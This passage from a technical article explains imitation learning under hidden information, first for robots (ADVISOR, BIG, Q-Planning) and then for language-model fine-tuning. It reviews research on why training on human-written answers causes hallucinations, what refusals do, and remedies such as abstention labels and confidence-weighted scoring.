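The benefit was smaller in more realistic tasks. When a simulated robot had to navigate to a given point, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 79% for reward alone and 77% for imitation alone. When the robot had to find a named object, ADVISOR led early in training but finished at 30%, slightly behind reward alone at 32%. These tasks took 50 and 100 million training steps, which is practical only in simulation, and the teacher was a program that could supply an action at every step. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022)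 also combines a fully informed expert with a reward, but does not use a second policy.

BIG, by Vuorio and colleagues, needs no reward signal. It works in three phases:

1. It infers from the demonstrations which rewards the demonstrator was probably pursuing, allowing for what only the demonstrator knew.
2. The engineer lists the states in which the robot may explore and supplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over what exploring is worth. The average of this prior is a fraction $k$ of the highest reward.
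3. The robot practises in a simulator with these rewards, and learns a policy that takes its past observations into account.

In the gold and tiger example, opening a door at random scores −45 on average. Under the same assumptions as before, listening once and then taking the gold, worth 10, scores $10k + 10$, so listening first is better for any $k$ above −5.5. Listening actually loses 1 point, so the true value of $k$ is −0.1, and even a very rough guess produces the right behaviour. But at $k = 1$ listening is worth as much as the gold, and the robot in Vuorio and colleagues' experiment never stopped listening.

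The largest test was a grid world with images as input, and a middle range of values worked there too. The experiments supplied the correct rule for inferring the hidden fact, so they don't show how well the method would work if it had to learn that rule. For a physical robot, the hardest parts are likely to be building the simulator and listing which states are safe to explore.

### Reinforcement learning after cloning

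When a clone already succeeds some of the time, it can learn from a reward to improve without a teacher. Much recent work updates the whole policy by reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute for models with billions of parameters and can damage what they learned from demonstrations. Two newer methods leave the clone's weights unchanged. DSRL (2025) trains a small network to choose the noise from which a diffusion policy generates its action. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-Planning, which trains a separate network to evaluate the actions that the clone proposes.

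That network, the *Q-function*, estimates how likely a chunk of actions is to lead to success, with later successes counting for less. It first trains on the demonstrations. At each decision, the clone generates 32 or 64 chunks $a^{(n)}$, and the robot executes their weighted average, with weights proportional to $e^{Q(a^{(n)})/\lambda}$. After each round of attempts, the Q-function trains on the successes and also on the failures, which a clone could not use because it would learn to reproduce them.

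On a real two-armed robot, Giridhar and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations and ran five rounds of 20 attempts per task:

| Task | Clone | Q-function trained on demonstrations only | After five rounds | Clone retrained on its own successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack plastic cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Put a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

If each figure comes from 20 attempts, 90% means 18 successes, and the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. The gains over the original clone are still much too large to be due to chance, but the gains from retraining on successes alone could be.

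In simulation, ten rounds raised success from 90% to 99% on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and from 83% to 91% on 47 two-arm tasks. With the same number of attempts on LIBERO-10, retraining on successes levelled off at 93.5%, and DSRL varied between 69% and 91%. Executing only the highest-scoring chunk gave 95% success.

Averaging chunks is surprising, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right can hit it. The Q-function's values lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the best chunk can get at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the worst, which is not enough to rule out such an average. The reported tasks apparently contain few choices between such paths. For a task with such choices, executing the single best chunk seems safer.

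Q-Planning also needs someone to label each real attempt as a success or failure, and it can only choose among behaviours the clone already proposes with reasonable probability. In the block task, learning from failures could at best teach the clone always to use the hand that is right more often, which would raise its correct choices from 58% to 70%. If the operator never leaned the robot over to look, the clone is unlikely to propose looking, and without such attempts the Q-function cannot learn that looking works. With a few demonstrations of looking, the clone would propose it too, and the robot could then learn from its own attempts when to look.

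## Training language models on answers written by people who know different things

In the robot tasks, the missing information was usually something in the scene, such as which side a block was on. For a language model, the missing information is often a fact that the person knew.

Developers first *pretrain* a chatbot's network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Then, in *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it on prompts paired with good answers, many of them written by people. This fine-tuning is behavioural cloning. The observation is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the same negative log-likelihood that trains a robot policy. But the writer also drew on memory and perhaps a search engine, while the model has only the prompt and what its weights retain from pretraining.

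### Answers the model has no basis for

Leo Gao described this problem in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A model that lacks a fact the writer had must average over the fact's possible values, as a robot does with a hidden cue. Sampling from that average means guessing the fact and writing as confidently as someone who knew it. Researchers call the resulting fluent but false statements *hallucinations*. The problem also occurs when the model and the writer have the same information but differ in skill. A writer who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that learns from that writer but is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely.

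John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder reported. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, along with its answer. If the model picked up that answer in pretraining, it learns to state information it already has. But if the question is about the title of the film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text never mentioned that film, the model learns to answer even when it lacks the information.

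Suppose a writer is asked on which day of the year a village school opened, looks it up and writes "14 March". The date was not in the pretraining text. Before fine-tuning, the model answers such questions with "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks a day at random, so its loss on the writer's answer is $-\ln(0.5/365) \approx 6.59$. Memorising the date would reduce this loss but would not help with any other question. Never saying "I don't know" reduces the loss by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but does so for every looked-up date in the training data. A model that picks up this habit will name a day even when asked for a date it hasn't learned, and will be right about once in 365 times.

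The mismatch can also make a model withhold what it knows. Suppose the writer can answer 70% of questions and writes "I don't know" to the rest, the model knows the answers to 60%, and the two sets are unrelated. On new questions of the same kind, the clone does this:

| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Clone answers | 42%, correct | 28%, made up |
| Clone says "I don't know" | 18%, withheld | 12%, honest |

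The model makes up two fifths of its answers. Real writers and models both tend to know famous facts, so their knowledge usually overlaps more than in this example. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that both errors also arise when one model trains on another's answers, since the two models know different things.

### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects Google's PaLM 2-S model. They collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They varied the share of unknown facts in fine-tuning sets of equal size.

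The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, but they did a lot if it continued. After the model had fully learned a set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point. The damage extended to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the model had learned to answer without grounds.

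But the model had known the answers to these questions, and a model that has merely learned always to answer should still get them right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a small model the countries of invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others were random identifiers. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both should have been equally harmful. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. In tests with 10,000 facts, the damage grew steadily as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal features.

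This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, although the model might also have learned to guess only about places with strange names. The result is not evidence against Gao and Schulman's main claim, which is about questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

The mix of known and unknown facts of each type matters, as well as the number of unknown facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a birth year. Replacing all the training facts about one attribute with unknown ones cut accuracy on known facts of that type by more than half. Even a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.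 The models' attention to the person's name had fallen, and adding a small number of known facts late in training largely reversed this.

### What a model says when it does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the claim about unknown answers more directly. They predicted that a model would respond to unfamiliar questions with the kinds of responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. For a multiple-choice test, they made the answers to unfamiliar training questions half B and half C. The model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions then approached the same split.

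They also trained models on short trivia questions. When they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The second case matches the table above, where the gaps in the writer's knowledge are unrelated to the gaps in the model's.

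In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in real fine-tuning data, using 3,468 prompts with answers from volunteers. They split the answers into single claims and questioned the model Qwen 3 4B about each claim that required knowledge. It consistently recalled 79.4% of these claims, so about a fifth were beyond its reliable knowledge.

They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Each model wrote biographies of 500 people, which software checked against Wikipedia:

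| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account. The refusals came from prompts where the model knew too little to answer, so when it knew everything in the other answers, the training data paired unfamiliar questions only with refusals. When half the claims in those answers were unknown to the model, the data also paired unfamiliar questions with answers. The experiment covers one small model, and the answers with no known claims were somewhat shorter.

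### Guessing that starts in pretraining or comes from scoring

Fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, because models also make things up before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of how often the model will need a fact that never appeared. If that share is $\mathrm{sr}$, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

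$$\mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With birthdays ($E = 364$), a billion examples and a fifth of the facts appearing once, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 18.9% of the time. It could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it trains on.

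In simulations from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models become overconfident about unfamiliar people as soon as they start learning facts in pretraining.

This part of the explanation is compatible with Gao's, since pretraining also copies authors who knew the birthdays they wrote down. The real alternative is that models guess because of how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so tuning a model for high scores encourages guessing.

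Experiments that changed one factor at a time show that the fine-tuning answers and the scoring can each matter. Kang et al. and Becker et al. changed only the fine-tuning answers, so pretraining statistics cannot explain the differences they found. In models trained by reinforcement learning, Kang et al. changed only the scoring. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when it scored 0. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes in a commercial chatbot.

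### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to limit the training answers to facts the model has already learned. Becker and colleagues removed claims the model could not recall and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. In the biography test, this raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500 and the number of supported claims fell by half. The method assumes that questioning a model reveals what it has learned, and it must be repeated for each model.

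Training a model on its own answers did not help in one set of tests, because those answers also contain errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) got its most factual results by training on a model's own answers after filtering them by the model's internal estimate of what was true. Keeping only the facts a model knows best can lower accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training on facts the model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

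Developers can instead train the model to abstain. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled facts unknown to the model as "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. This method requires labels based on gaps in the model's knowledge rather than the writer's.

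*Giving the model the writer's sources* removes the mismatch. If the prompt includes the page with the school's opening date, the model can learn to read the date from the page. Goldberg considers supervised training very effective for questions about a supplied text. Gao objects that writers rely on so much unstated information that some will be left out, and the model gives no sign when this happens. The model also needs sources when people use it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that developers can train a model to decide when to search.

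Writers who already know an answer have no reason to express doubt, but training a model on text without expressions of doubt can make it worse at reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 800 of their own solutions, generated with such expressions suppressed. On a mathematics contest, one model's score fell from 50% to 30% and another's from 16.7% to 3.3%. A related risk arises when a student model learns from a teacher that is a copy of itself with access to the reference answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the teacher could rescue 77% of failed partial solutions, compared with 37% for the student. The student cannot fully copy the teacher because it never receives the answer.

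To limit damage to old facts, Kaplan and colleagues penalise changes in the model's predictions relative to an earlier version. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The penalty does not teach the model to recognise what it doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can teach that, because it scores the model's own answers, including its wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target $t$ in the question, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$, an error loses 9 points. The 2026 version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls such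 tests "open rubric" evaluations. Goldberg adds that a model which never says "I don't know" cannot earn points for it, so it needs some supervised examples first.

The effect of reinforcement learning on hallucination depends on the reward. Commenters on Goldberg's post pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, the largest model hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But in OLMo 3, an openly documented model that Becker and colleagues tested, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after training on preferences and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals also rose, from 9 to 229.

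For long answers, the reward often has to come from a second model, which may also lack the relevant facts. Kang and colleagues found that overrating unfamiliar answers did more harm than underrating them, so they trained reward models not to give high scores to claims the models could not evaluate. This made the generated biographies and plot summaries more accurate.
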